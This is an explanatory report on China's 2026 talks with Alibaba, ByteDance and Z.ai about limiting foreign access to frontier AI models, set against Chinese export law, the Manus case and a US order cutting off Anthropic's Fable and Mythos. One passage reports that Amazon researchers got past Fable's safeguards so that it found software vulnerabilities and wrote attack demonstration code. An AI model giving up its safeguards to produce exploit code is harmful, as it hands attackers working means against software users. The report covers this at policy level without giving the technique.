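# China's 2026 talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on limiting foreign access to advanced AI models

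## How an AI model crosses a border, and who in China can stop it

In June and early July 2026, officials from China's Ministry of Commerce met the technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. Reuters reported the meetings on 7 July, citing three unnamed people, and The Straits Times also ran the story as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The scope of any limits was still under discussion at the time, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

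"Limiting access" can mean several things, because foreigners can use a Chinese model in several ways. These differ mainly in who holds the weights, the file of numbers that a model learns in training. Users who have that file and enough computing hardware can run and modify the model without its developer, while other users depend on someone else's servers.

### Four ways to use a Chinese model from abroad

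The simplest route is an app or a website. A user in Jakarta types a question, which goes to a server run by the developer. The server computes an answer with the model's weights and sends back only that answer, so the user never holds any part of the model. The developer can close the account, block a whole country's internet addresses or take the service down, and the Chinese state can order it to do any of these because it has authority over the developer. Some people can get around a country block by disguising their location, but they can't get around a full shutdown.

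An API (application programming interface) works the same way, except that a program uses the model instead of a person. A foreign company's software sends requests to the model and gets answers back, perhaps thousands of times an hour, and the company may have built its own product using them. The weights again stay with the developer. Cutting off an API is technically as easy as closing an app, but it can do more damage because every product that relies on it also stops working. A model that outsiders can reach only through services like these is called a closed model.

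The US government imposed such a cut-off in June 2026, when it ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide.

The third way is through a copy on a cloud outside China, and the developer's control over that copy depends on who runs the cloud and how they got it. If the developer runs the foreign data centre, it still holds the weights and can switch the service off, but the weights are now within a foreign court's jurisdiction. A developer that has given a copy to a customer or cloud company under contract can end the contract, withhold updates and sue, but it cannot make the copy stop working unless it built a technical lock into the software. If a cloud company has taken a model that was free to download,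 the developer may have no contract to end.

Downloading is the fourth way a model can cross a border. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), places models along a gradient, from those closed to everyone outside the developer to those anyone may download under some licence. An open-weight model is one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. People often call such models "open-source", but many specialists reserve that word for models whose developers also share their training data and code, which few do. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each have both closed and open-weight models.

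Chinese officials later drew nearly the same legal distinction. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed new controls on AI technology, and a spokesperson explained which overseas business they would cover. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Setting up a restricted model on servers abroad would therefore count as a technology export, though the rules would be easier if the developer used its own cloud. Serving the same model to foreigners through an API, an app or a web page would not count as a technology export.

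Possession of the weights doesn't fully explain what the controls cover. The spokesperson said they also exclude lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, even though the user then holds a small file of weights. Presumably officials don't consider the cut-down version worth guarding, but the spokesperson gave no reason.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A downloaded copy of a model runs without contacting the developer, even on a machine with no internet connection, and its owner can copy it again or retrain it into a model with a different name. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the file, but not where all the copies are. Deleting the model from a download site stops new downloads there but does not affect existing copies, including those on other download sites. The developer could try to change the licence or go to court, but a court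 can act only against identifiable holders within its jurisdiction.

A government that wants to control open-weight models has to act before they are released. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits under discussion might apply only to future models. Reuters reported no reason for this, but it is hard to see how a limit could work on models that anyone could already download. The commerce and science ministries' October proposal similarly left out technology that had already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), the notice that opened the draft to public comment.

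A rule on future releases would still matter, because a downloaded model stays the same unless its holder has the skill and hardware to train it further. Foreign users would stop getting the free upgrades they were used to. But a government can't easily restrict an open-weight model to domestic use. One person in the country with the file and an internet connection could send it abroad, with the same effect as if the developer had published it worldwide. In practice, keeping a model in the country means keeping it closed or giving the weights only to holders whom the state trusts and can punish.

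### The ministry and the planner

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM), which oversees China's export rules, led the talks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also attended. The NDRC has power over investment too, and in April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which Reuters did not report at the meetings, together write the list of technologies that cannot be freely exported.

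That list belongs to one of two separate legal systems through which China controls exports. An AI model could in principle fall under either.

### The export catalogue

The older system regulates technology as a matter of trade, under the Foreign Trade Law and a set of regulations on technology imports and exports. It operates through the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that Article 20 of the law gives the power to issue the list and that the ministries had adjusted it repeatedly since 2001. The July 2025 revision was the fourth, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a briefing from JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion body.

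The catalogue covers prohibited technologies, which may not be exported at all, and restricted technologies, which may be exported with a licence from the commerce authorities. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a full English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists 23 prohibited items and 109 restricted ones. The prohibited items include techniques for making Xuan paper (a calligraphy paper), refining rare earths and encrypting satellite control signals. Each item has a name and a set of "control points" that define which techniques it covers. Some control points give exact numerical thresholds, while others are very loosely worded.

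The two ministries' published principles also allow them to list a technology to protect national security, the public interest or public morality, to protect health or the environment, or under other laws or treaties. The grounds for prohibiting and restricting are nearly identical, so readers cannot tell from them which a new technology will face. The catalogue also doesn't explain how officials judge licence applications, which CSET's translators note is covered by other laws and regulations.

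Chinese specialists have complained about this looseness too. Polk (2026), in *Rethinking Technology Export Controls*, a newsletter from the consultancy Trivium China, summarised a March 2026 paper by researchers at four state-affiliated institutes who called the management of the catalogue "weak". They proposed that a technology should go on the restricted list only if it passed three tests:

- China leads the world in it and it matters strategically.
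- It is mature enough to control, and buyers cannot easily get it elsewhere.
- The cost of the restriction to China is bearable.

In a trial run, the researchers picked out 63 technologies, but they lacked the time and data to assess whether buyers had substitutes or what a restriction would cost. Those look like the hardest things to assess for AI models. A foreign customer who loses a Chinese model can often turn to an American one, or to an older Chinese one already downloaded. The paper is research, not policy, but Trivium expected it to inform top-level debate.

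"Export" in this system covers more than sales. In the October notice, the ministries asked companies to register transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases in which a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. At least on paper, they also treat open-sourcing as an export, even when the download is free, but they propose to license open-source AI exports automatically.

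An API does not count, but the law could still cover it. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), the revised Foreign Trade Law in force since 1 March 2026, deals with goods and technology in one chapter and international trade in services in another. The revision lets authorities ban or restrict trade in services linked to activities that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, according to Caixin's *China Revises Foreign Trade Law to Include National Security* (2025). Selling API access to foreigners looks much like a service. This power would be an obvious choice if Beijing wanted a formal basis for cutting off that access, although the spokesperson did not mention it in October.

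### The dual-use regime

The second system covers dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and has its own regulations and control list. China has used it to curb exports of gallium, graphite and rare earths. Polk's newsletter describes its recent use as retaliation in the contest with Washington, and the catalogue as routine industrial policy. The commerce ministry or an authorised local counterpart issues licences, and customs officers release the goods only after checking the licence, according to a guide for exporters by Zhongshen.

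The dual-use system also lets the ministry restrict exports to particular foreign entities. On 22 June 2026, in the same weeks as the AI talks, it barred exports of dual-use items to ten American entities (Xinhua, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). The catalogue, by contrast, controls exports by type of technology, and the spokesperson said its October revision was not aimed at any country or entity.

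*关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), the two ministries' notice for the July 2025 revision, places dual-use technologies under export control, the second system. If officials judged a model to be militarily useful, it could therefore move to that system, and MOFCOM could then forbid its export to named buyers. For AI models in 2026, MOFCOM chose the catalogue.

Either way, export controls are harder to enforce on a file than on a shipment. Gallium has to go through customs. For solar technology, the ministry told exporters in October that they would need their licence to complete foreign-exchange, banking, tax and customs formalities, which gives officials several chances to catch an unlicensed deal. When a company posts model weights online for free, there is no payment or shipment for officials to check, so the control has to deter the company beforehand through fear of the penalty.

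### TikTok and the August 2020 revision

China had already extended the catalogue to software once, in the summer of 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of the American business of TikTok, its video app, under pressure from the US government. On 28 August the commerce and science ministries published a revised catalogue that added "personalised push" technology to the restricted part. The entry named no company but described the technology that makes TikTok work. In CSET's translation, it covers techniques for learning a user's preferences, tracking them in real time and matching them with content, after continuous training on massive data.

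TikTok's foreign users had received such recommendations for years without getting the algorithm, which ran on the company's servers, much as a closed model does. But a buyer would expect to get the code. After the revision ByteDance could still offer the brand and the user accounts, but it needed a licence from Beijing to hand over restricted recommendation technology from China. This gave the two ministries a say over a sale that Washington was trying to force, without prohibiting anything. Experts advised the company to pause the talks and complete the licensing procedure, according to IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*. The advice fitted the regulations of the time, which required an exporter of restricted technology to obtain a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before entering substantive negotiations, and a licence after signing the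 contract.

The entry was still in the catalogue in July 2025, as point 18 of item 086501X, "information processing technology". The item dates from 2008, as its first two digits show, and the ministries added the entry to it later. Point 16 of the same item restricts AI interactive interfaces specialised for Chinese and for minority languages. Before the October 2026 draft, this was the closest the catalogue's software section came to covering chatbots.

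## April to June 2026: why Beijing moved to guard its AI

In the first half of 2026, Chinese authorities investigated an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, blocked its sale to an American company, put leading AI staff under travel controls and tightened the rules on overseas investment. These steps applied to companies, people and money, and foreigners could still use Chinese models. On 12 June, at about the time the Chinese talks began, a US government order cut foreigners off from two American models. Most of the Chinese measures came before that order, so the talks did not necessarily copy it.

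### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans tasks and carries them out using other software. Engineers at Butterfly Effect Technology in Beijing developed the early version, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. A sister company in Singapore had existed since about 2023. After Manus came out in March 2025, the American investor Benchmark led a US$75 million funding round, and in mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. On 29 December it announced it was joining Meta. The two companies never disclosed a price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion, and other press estimates went as high as $2.5 billion.

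Many Chinese founders had taken the same route, a practice nicknamed "Singapore washing". DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, described relocation as a popular way to reach international capital, and some start-ups went further and tried to cut every tie with China to avoid American restrictions.

On 8 January 2026, ten days after the Meta announcement, the commerce ministry's spokesperson He Yadong said that the ministry and other departments would assess the deal under the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data and cross-border mergers. The spokesperson did not accuse anyone of breaking a law. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder's *China investigates Meta's Manus acquisition for export control violations*, a narrower question was whether Manus should have obtained an export licence before it moved staff and technology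 to Singapore and then sold the business.

The ministry might have struggled to show that the export catalogue covered Manus's technology. The closest entry was a narrow one on Chinese and minority-language interfaces, and the Chambers analysis, by a Chinese disputes lawyer, found no public evidence that the technology fell under it. The state eventually blocked the sale under a different law.

The investigation had already reached the founders. Asia Times reported that on 25 March the authorities barred Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving China after a meeting with the NDRC, the state planner. The Financial Times also reported a bar, but the Wall Street Journal reported that they were advised not to leave for the time being. Asked about it on 2 April, the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation. The evidence for exit bans therefore comes from press reports, which disagree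 about whether the founders received formal orders.

The decision on the sale, by contrast, is official. The NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for national security issued it on 27 April. The office prohibited foreign investment in what it called the Manus acquisition project and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The only reason the office gave was that the decision accorded with laws and regulations.

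Under the rules for these reviews, the office prohibits an investment when it finds an effect on national security. If the parties have already completed the deal, they must return things to how they were before it, and they cannot appeal or sue. National security was therefore the implied legal ground. The office didn't explain which technology, data or people it wanted to keep in China, or how a sale between an American and a Singaporean company counted as foreign investment in China. The Chambers author infers that the law also covers indirect investment, and that officials treated Manus as one continuous project with Chinese origins, whatever its owner's address.

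Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", as MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026) reported. According to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Meta was arguing about whether the paperwork was in order, while Beijing was arguing about whether a strategic capability was passing to a competitor. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, wrote in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that Beijing's order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector since the review rules took effect in 2021. The parties complied slowly, and in August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of the data generated in the meantime.

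Others offered reasons that the office had not given. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, called the decision unusual in its timing and force and pointed to international AI competition entering a "white-hot stage". O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note from an American law firm, described the timing as "hardly accidental" given the rivalry between China and the United States. Both readings are plausible, though neither is a finding by the office, and the first probably reflects how officials wanted the public to see the case.

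Two of Reuters' sources for its July story on the talks, and a third person, said that in 2026 China had also opened investigations into whether AI start-ups other than Manus had broken export control laws by moving abroad. Officials have confirmed only the Manus investigation, and the Straits Times, which carried the story, did not name the other start-ups. RSIS reports that AI founders were warned in about March against transferring talent abroad, and that another Chinese start-up, MicoMind, distanced itself from American businesses afterwards.

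### Travel approval for AI staff

On 26 May Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad. The firms included Alibaba, which Reuters later reported had attended the talks, and DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model made Chinese AI widely known abroad in 2025.

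China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and state firms are known to hold senior managers' passports. Extending travel controls to private companies was unusual. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, reported that officials were choosing people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer, and that those already informed of the curbs included founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers previously had to report their trips, but not necessarily wait for permission. A year earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal, the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

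The evidence for this requirement is weaker than for the Manus order. No agency published it, and the industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg. In *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, Ghosh (2026) wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. The number of people covered is unknown.

Travel controls guard researchers' knowledge, which export rules on files can miss. A researcher who knows how a company prepared its data and trained its model can help a competitor build a similar one without taking any files across the border. Bloomberg's sources said that preventing technology leaks was a key policy goal, though they did not necessarily tie the travel rule to Manus. The rule also has a drawback for the companies, because an engineer who hopes to work internationally now has a reason to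 leave before becoming important enough to need permission.

### The June rules on overseas deals

On 1 June the government published the Regulation on Outbound Investment, a decree of the State Council, China's cabinet. The regulation has 34 articles and is in force from 1 July, according to Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). Officials from the justice ministry, the NDRC and the commerce ministry explained the text in a published interview.

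The regulation applies to investors in China, including individual residents, who acquire ownership or control of something abroad. Two of its articles are most relevant to AI, based on the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*.

Article 13 bars investors from transferring abroad any technology, service or data whose export Chinese law prohibits, and requires them to get authorisation before transferring restricted ones. Sending engineers abroad, training people overseas or giving technical guidance across the border can count as a transfer, so a company that moved its engineers to Singapore one by one could break the rule without signing a technology contract.

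But Article 13 covers only what other rules already prohibit or restrict. In June 2026 the export catalogue had little on AI models beyond the language interfaces and recommendation technology described above. So the new article would have little effect on most models until the ministries put the technology on a control list.

Under Article 15, the NDRC, the commerce ministry and other departments review outbound investments that affect or may affect national security, along with transfers and disposals of the related assets. This seems useful for future cases like Manus. In April the office had to treat an offshore purchase as indirect foreign investment in China. Under the new review, officials could instead directly examine a Chinese investor's sale of an overseas company. It is less clear how far the review covers founders who own such companies personally, because the regulation leaves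 the detailed rules for individuals to the NDRC and the commerce ministry.

Some observers suspected that the Manus case had helped push the regulation through. Geopolitechs notes that neither the text nor the official explanation mentions any particular case, and the dates allow for only limited influence. Outbound investment was already in the State Council's 2025 legislative plan before Meta bought Manus. The justice ministry then consulted more than 100 public bodies in three rounds. According to Yeni Şafak's *Beijing tightens outbound investment rules with security focus* (2026), the State Council approved the text on 17 April and Premier Li Qiang signed it on 5 May. Approval therefore came ten days before the Manus order. Officials said the regulation was needed because geopolitical risk and international competition had grown, and rules issued by individual ministries were no longer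 enough.

### Mythos and the American cut-off

In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that worried both governments, as a tool for finding flaws in widely used software. According to Quartz (2026), the company reported that an early version had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other programs. Such findings can help defenders repair the software or attackers break into it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave a variant to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix weaknesses first. The Council on Foreign Relations described this programme, called Project Glasswing.

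On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both were the same underlying model.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put both versions under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The company would need a licence before giving access to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and could face civil and criminal penalties for not complying, according to a Bloomberg account of the letter carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

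The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic shut out Americans too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality.

Reuters saw the letter and reported, in a story carried by Dawn, that Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details. The company traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the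 order did little to stop Chinese users from finding the reported flaws, though it did deny them Fable's other abilities.

In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the US House of Representatives also asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority for the order, give the facts behind the military-intelligence risk and say whether it had followed the required consultation process.

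The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

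Mythos, by contrast, was available only to some "trusted" American organisations when Reuters reported on the Chinese talks a week later. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The formal export controls lasted 18 days, but they were never the main obstacle for Chinese users, because Anthropic had not offered Mythos to the general public in any country.

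### Chinese fears of Mythos

Two of Reuters' three main sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. No official has said this on the record, but a Bloomberg report from August gives it some support. Unnamed people said officials in Beijing saw the model as a potential offensive cyber weapon, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

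In a June speech at ISC.AI, a cybersecurity conference in Beijing, Zhou Hongyi compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and argued that China needed an equivalent as a deterrent. Zhou founded 360, a security company that sells to Chinese businesses and government bodies, and he sits on the country's top political advisory body. He warned of "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses but China could not do the same to theirs. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quoted him as saying that Washington issued its order on Fable because it wanted sole possession of the capability and could not tolerate the risk of someone unlocking it in the public version.

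Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) noted that Zhou used the speech to pitch a system made by his own company, 360. The company said that its tool had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, but Reuters could not verify the figures. Zhou also had a commercial interest in his claim that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind American ones in basic capability, since his product would make up for the gap. His speech is good evidence that Chinese security circles took the fear seriously by June, but weaker evidence of what the commerce ministry thought.

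Some Chinese distrust extended to Claude, Anthropic's general line of models. Alibaba had recently banned its staff from using Claude for fear of surveillance, according to Knobloch's article *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* on the German technology site heise.

Keeping a Chinese model at home does nothing to repair the software that Mythos, an American model, might attack. Fear of Mythos may still have led officials to consider limits on Chinese models because Chinese companies were about to build similar ones. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, estimated that a Chinese model in the class of Mythos would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. If officials believed him, they had to consider whether to let Z.ai or anyone else publish such a model for anyone to download, including people in the United States. This explanation would fit the talks' attention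 to unreleased models, but it is an inference. In the published account, the two sources describe the worry about Mythos but do not give it as the reason for the meetings.

### Was Beijing copying Washington?

Several Chinese measures came before the American order of 12 June, so the order cannot have caused them. The commerce ministry opened the Manus assessment in January, and the NDRC blocked the sale in April. Bloomberg's travel report and the publication of the investment regulation also came before the order. Mythos cannot explain the start of the Manus case either, because Anthropic did not introduce it until April.

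It is less clear whether the talks began before or after Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported on 7 July that the meetings had taken place over the past month, which puts the first in early or mid-June, within a few days of the letter. Reuters did not report that anyone at the meetings mentioned the letter.

One good reason to suspect American influence is that the American order limited foreigners' use of a model, which was the subject of the talks and which no earlier Chinese measure had done. Officials already thinking about the subject would surely have noticed the order. But Chinese legal experts had proposed a similar limit before Lutnick's letter. At a roundtable in May, they suggested barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. Reuters found the proposal in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. It doesn't show that the commerce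 ministry took the idea from them.

Looser imitation is harder to rule out. Chinese officials had seen how years of tightening US controls on chip exports and on American investment in Chinese technology affected their own companies. They could have learned from this to treat AI as a strategic asset without copying any single order. The available evidence doesn't show whether they did or whether, more simply, two rival governments reached similar conclusions about the same technology.

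The American cut-off gave Chinese companies a reason to stay open. On 15 June, the Monday after the order, shares in Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, rose by more than 30% after the company released GLM-5.2, its latest open-weight model. When some frontier models could suddenly disappear, the company posted, "we choose to believe in a different path", according to Fortune (2026). Within about three weeks, Reuters reported that Z.ai was among the companies discussing with the commerce ministry whether to limit foreign access to China's best models.

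## June to 7 July 2026: what Reuters' sources said about the talks

In early July almost all public knowledge of the talks came from one Reuters story (the July report), which The Straits Times carried in full. Reuters attributed it to three people familiar with the discussions, who were not authorised to speak to the media and declined to be named. It did not describe their jobs or say whether any of them had attended the talks. They may work for the companies or ministries involved, since outsiders would not usually need permission to talk, but that is a guess. Two of them may have heard about the meetings from the same colleague, in which case the story would have fewer than three independent sources.

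All three described the meetings, but some of the other claims came from only one or two of them.

| Claim in the July report | Number of people | What Reuters left open |
|---|---|---|
| Over the past month, officials met top technology firms about possibly restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three | How many meetings there were, and on which days |
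| Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended | Three | Whether other companies did |
| The commerce ministry led the meetings, and participants discussed limits on both closed models and "more open versions" | Two | Which kinds of foreign access |
| Officials discussed using the national security law to punish anyone who leaks or steals a company's own AI technology | One | Who would be liable, and the penalty |
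| Officials raised possible new measures on who can fund domestic AI start-ups | One (the same person) | Which investors |
| The scope was still under discussion, and the limits might apply only to future models | Two | What counts as a future model |
| Officials from the state planner, the NDRC, attended | Not given | What part they played |

When fewer sources described a detail, the others did not necessarily disagree. They may not have known about it, or they may have known about a different meeting. Reuters did not specify whether the same two people described both the limits on closed and open models and the unsettled scope.

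All three people described talks about potentially restricting access. Reuters did not report that the ministry had made a decision or shown the companies a draft.

The companies present "included" the three that Reuters named, so there may have been others. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two start-ups with well-known open-weight models, are not on the list, but the ministry may still have met them. It is also unclear whether officials met the companies together or separately. In a joint meeting, the companies would probably have been reluctant to describe their unreleased models in detail in front of competitors, so the ministry would have learned less about them.

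The claim about closed and open models is hard to interpret because limits on access could take different forms. For an open-weight model, a limit has to come before release. For a closed model, officials could stop foreigners from using the app or API, or they could allow that use and only stop the developer from moving the weights to a server abroad. Reuters did not report which of these the participants discussed. The October draft took the second, narrower approach, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Officials may have wanted something broader in June, but the July report is not good evidence that they meant to cut off foreign customers of closed models.

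### The single source on leaks and funding

Only one person told Reuters about the two ideas that went beyond foreign access, and both claims are weakly worded. Officials "talked about" the leak offence and "raised the possibility" of funding limits, phrases that could describe anything from an agenda item to an official thinking aloud.

Both ideas had precedents, though. Bloomberg's sources had already described preventing technology leaks as a goal of the travel controls on AI staff. Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing had previously told several leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, that they needed government approval before accepting American capital. These precedents make the single source's account more believable, but they also make it less clear what would be new about the "new measures". The measures might turn instructions to individual companies into a general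 rule, or cover investors from other countries. The NDRC reviews foreign investment, so its presence at the talks would fit a discussion of funding, but Reuters did not report who raised the subject.

### Which models counted as the most advanced

The limits under discussion concerned only the "most advanced" models, which specialists call frontier models. Such limits would not affect most Chinese models, including older versions and the small models that companies run cheaply for simple tasks. By November 2026 Alibaba had published more than 470 open-weight models in its Qwen family, with over 4 billion downloads, according to the China Youth Daily report *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026). If officials held back only the best model in each new series, foreign developers could still download nearly all the others.

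If the limits applied only to future models, foreigners would have kept access to even the best Chinese models available in July. Reuters itself, rather than its sources, predicted that limits on access would probably raise costs for many businesses. If the limits covered only future frontier models, costs would rise gradually, as the models still available to foreigners fell further behind.

Reuters reported no test for distinguishing a frontier model from an ordinary one. The simplest explanation is that officials had not settled on one, since two of the sources said the scope was still open. Officials also may not have needed one yet, because a ministry talking directly to a few companies can name the models it is worried about. An entry in the export catalogue needs a written definition that any exporter can apply.

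Writing such a definition is difficult. "Most advanced" could mean the best in China or the best in the world, which differed in July. Webster (2026), a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the consensus in Silicon Valley put the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Perhaps no open Chinese model would have counted as frontier by a strict worldwide standard, while at least one would always count by a Chinese standard, however far behind the Americans it was.

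A fixed number avoids that problem but creates others. If officials restricted every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, ordinary models might exceed the limit in a year or two, while a more efficient developer might build an equally capable model that stayed under it. Officials could instead test models for particular dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, but only after the developer had trained the model, and a test can miss abilities that users later discover. The commerce ministry did not propose a technical threshold until October.

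Webster hypothesizes that officials could consider limiting only future models because China is behind the United States in AI. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. Officials may believe this would give them time to block a Chinese release. None of Reuters' sources gave this reason.

### What Reuters could not find out

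Reuters could not learn how any new restrictions might work. The possibilities included an entry in the export catalogue, a licence for each model, a security review before release, and a private instruction to each company. It was also unclear whether or when any limits would take effect.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". A private instruction would be the hardest method to detect, because outsiders might notice only that a company had stopped releasing the weights of its best models, and companies sometimes do this for their own reasons. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the most likely reason is commercial, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and wants customers to use it.

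The commerce ministry, the NDRC, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Alibaba and ByteDance also did not immediately respond to the financial news site Benzinga, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). The July report therefore had no on-the-record confirmation or denial. The silence is weak evidence either way, because a company has little to gain from discussing a private meeting with its regulator, and a ministry that has not made up its mind may have nothing to announce.

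### The May roundtable and its three tiers

Reuters could not report a mechanism for limiting access, so it suggested that a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts on rules for open-source AI might offer "some hints". It wrote that participants had proposed a three-tier system, citing a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis (Cheung and Wang, 2026), cites a court text of 24 May about a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's Intellectual Property Court had convened. This is almost certainly the discussion that Reuters meant, because the month, the subject, the court and the three tiers all match. But Cheung and Wang attribute the tiers to one speaker, Chen Bing of Nankai University, not to the participants as a group, and they describe the tiers differently from Reuters.

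| Tier | Reuters' summary | Chen's proposal, according to Cheung and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Basic open-source tools: a simple filing | Basic and general-purpose open-source technology: a regulatory filing |
| Middle | More advanced technologies: a security review | Strategic and frontier open-source technology: export controls and a security assessment |
| Highest | The most sensitive frontier models: no public release, or domestic use only | Core technology bearing on national security: in principle no open-sourcing, or only limited opening within a strictly controlled scope |

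Reuters mentions frontier models in the highest tier, whereas Chen put frontier technology in the middle one. The difference could decide whether a company like Z.ai may publish its best model. Under Chen's proposal, it could still publish a frontier model that passed the security assessment and complied with export controls. Only technology that officials considered core to national security would normally stay closed. The two versions are compatible if "the most sensitive frontier models" are a small minority of frontier models, but a reader of Reuters' summary could easily conclude that Chen wanted to keep all frontier models in China.

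Reuters also left out the middle tier's export controls, although they are the part of the proposal closest to the commerce ministry's work. The phrase "restricted to domestic use" differs slightly from opening a technology "within a strictly controlled scope". The second phrase suggests giving the weights to a small group of approved holders, which would be easier to enforce than a download open to everyone in China.

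Chen's tiers apply only to open-source technology, not to foreigners' use of closed models, which two of Reuters' sources said the ministry's meetings also covered.

The proposal was a scholar's advice, not the commerce ministry's plan. The court that convened the roundtable does not write the export catalogue, and neither Reuters nor Cheung and Wang mention anyone from the ministry taking part. Reuters also did not report that officials raised the tiers with the companies.

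Some at the roundtable also argued for openness. Gu Lingyun, a Beijing academic, worried that nobody can recall published weights or trace where they go, but also described open weights in China as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Cheung and Wang explain the implications for sovereignty by pointing to government, financial and military users, who need the weights to run a model offline and train it on classified data. Once they hold the weights, no supplier can cut them off. A general ban on publishing weights would make this harder, which may be why Chen proposed tiers instead.

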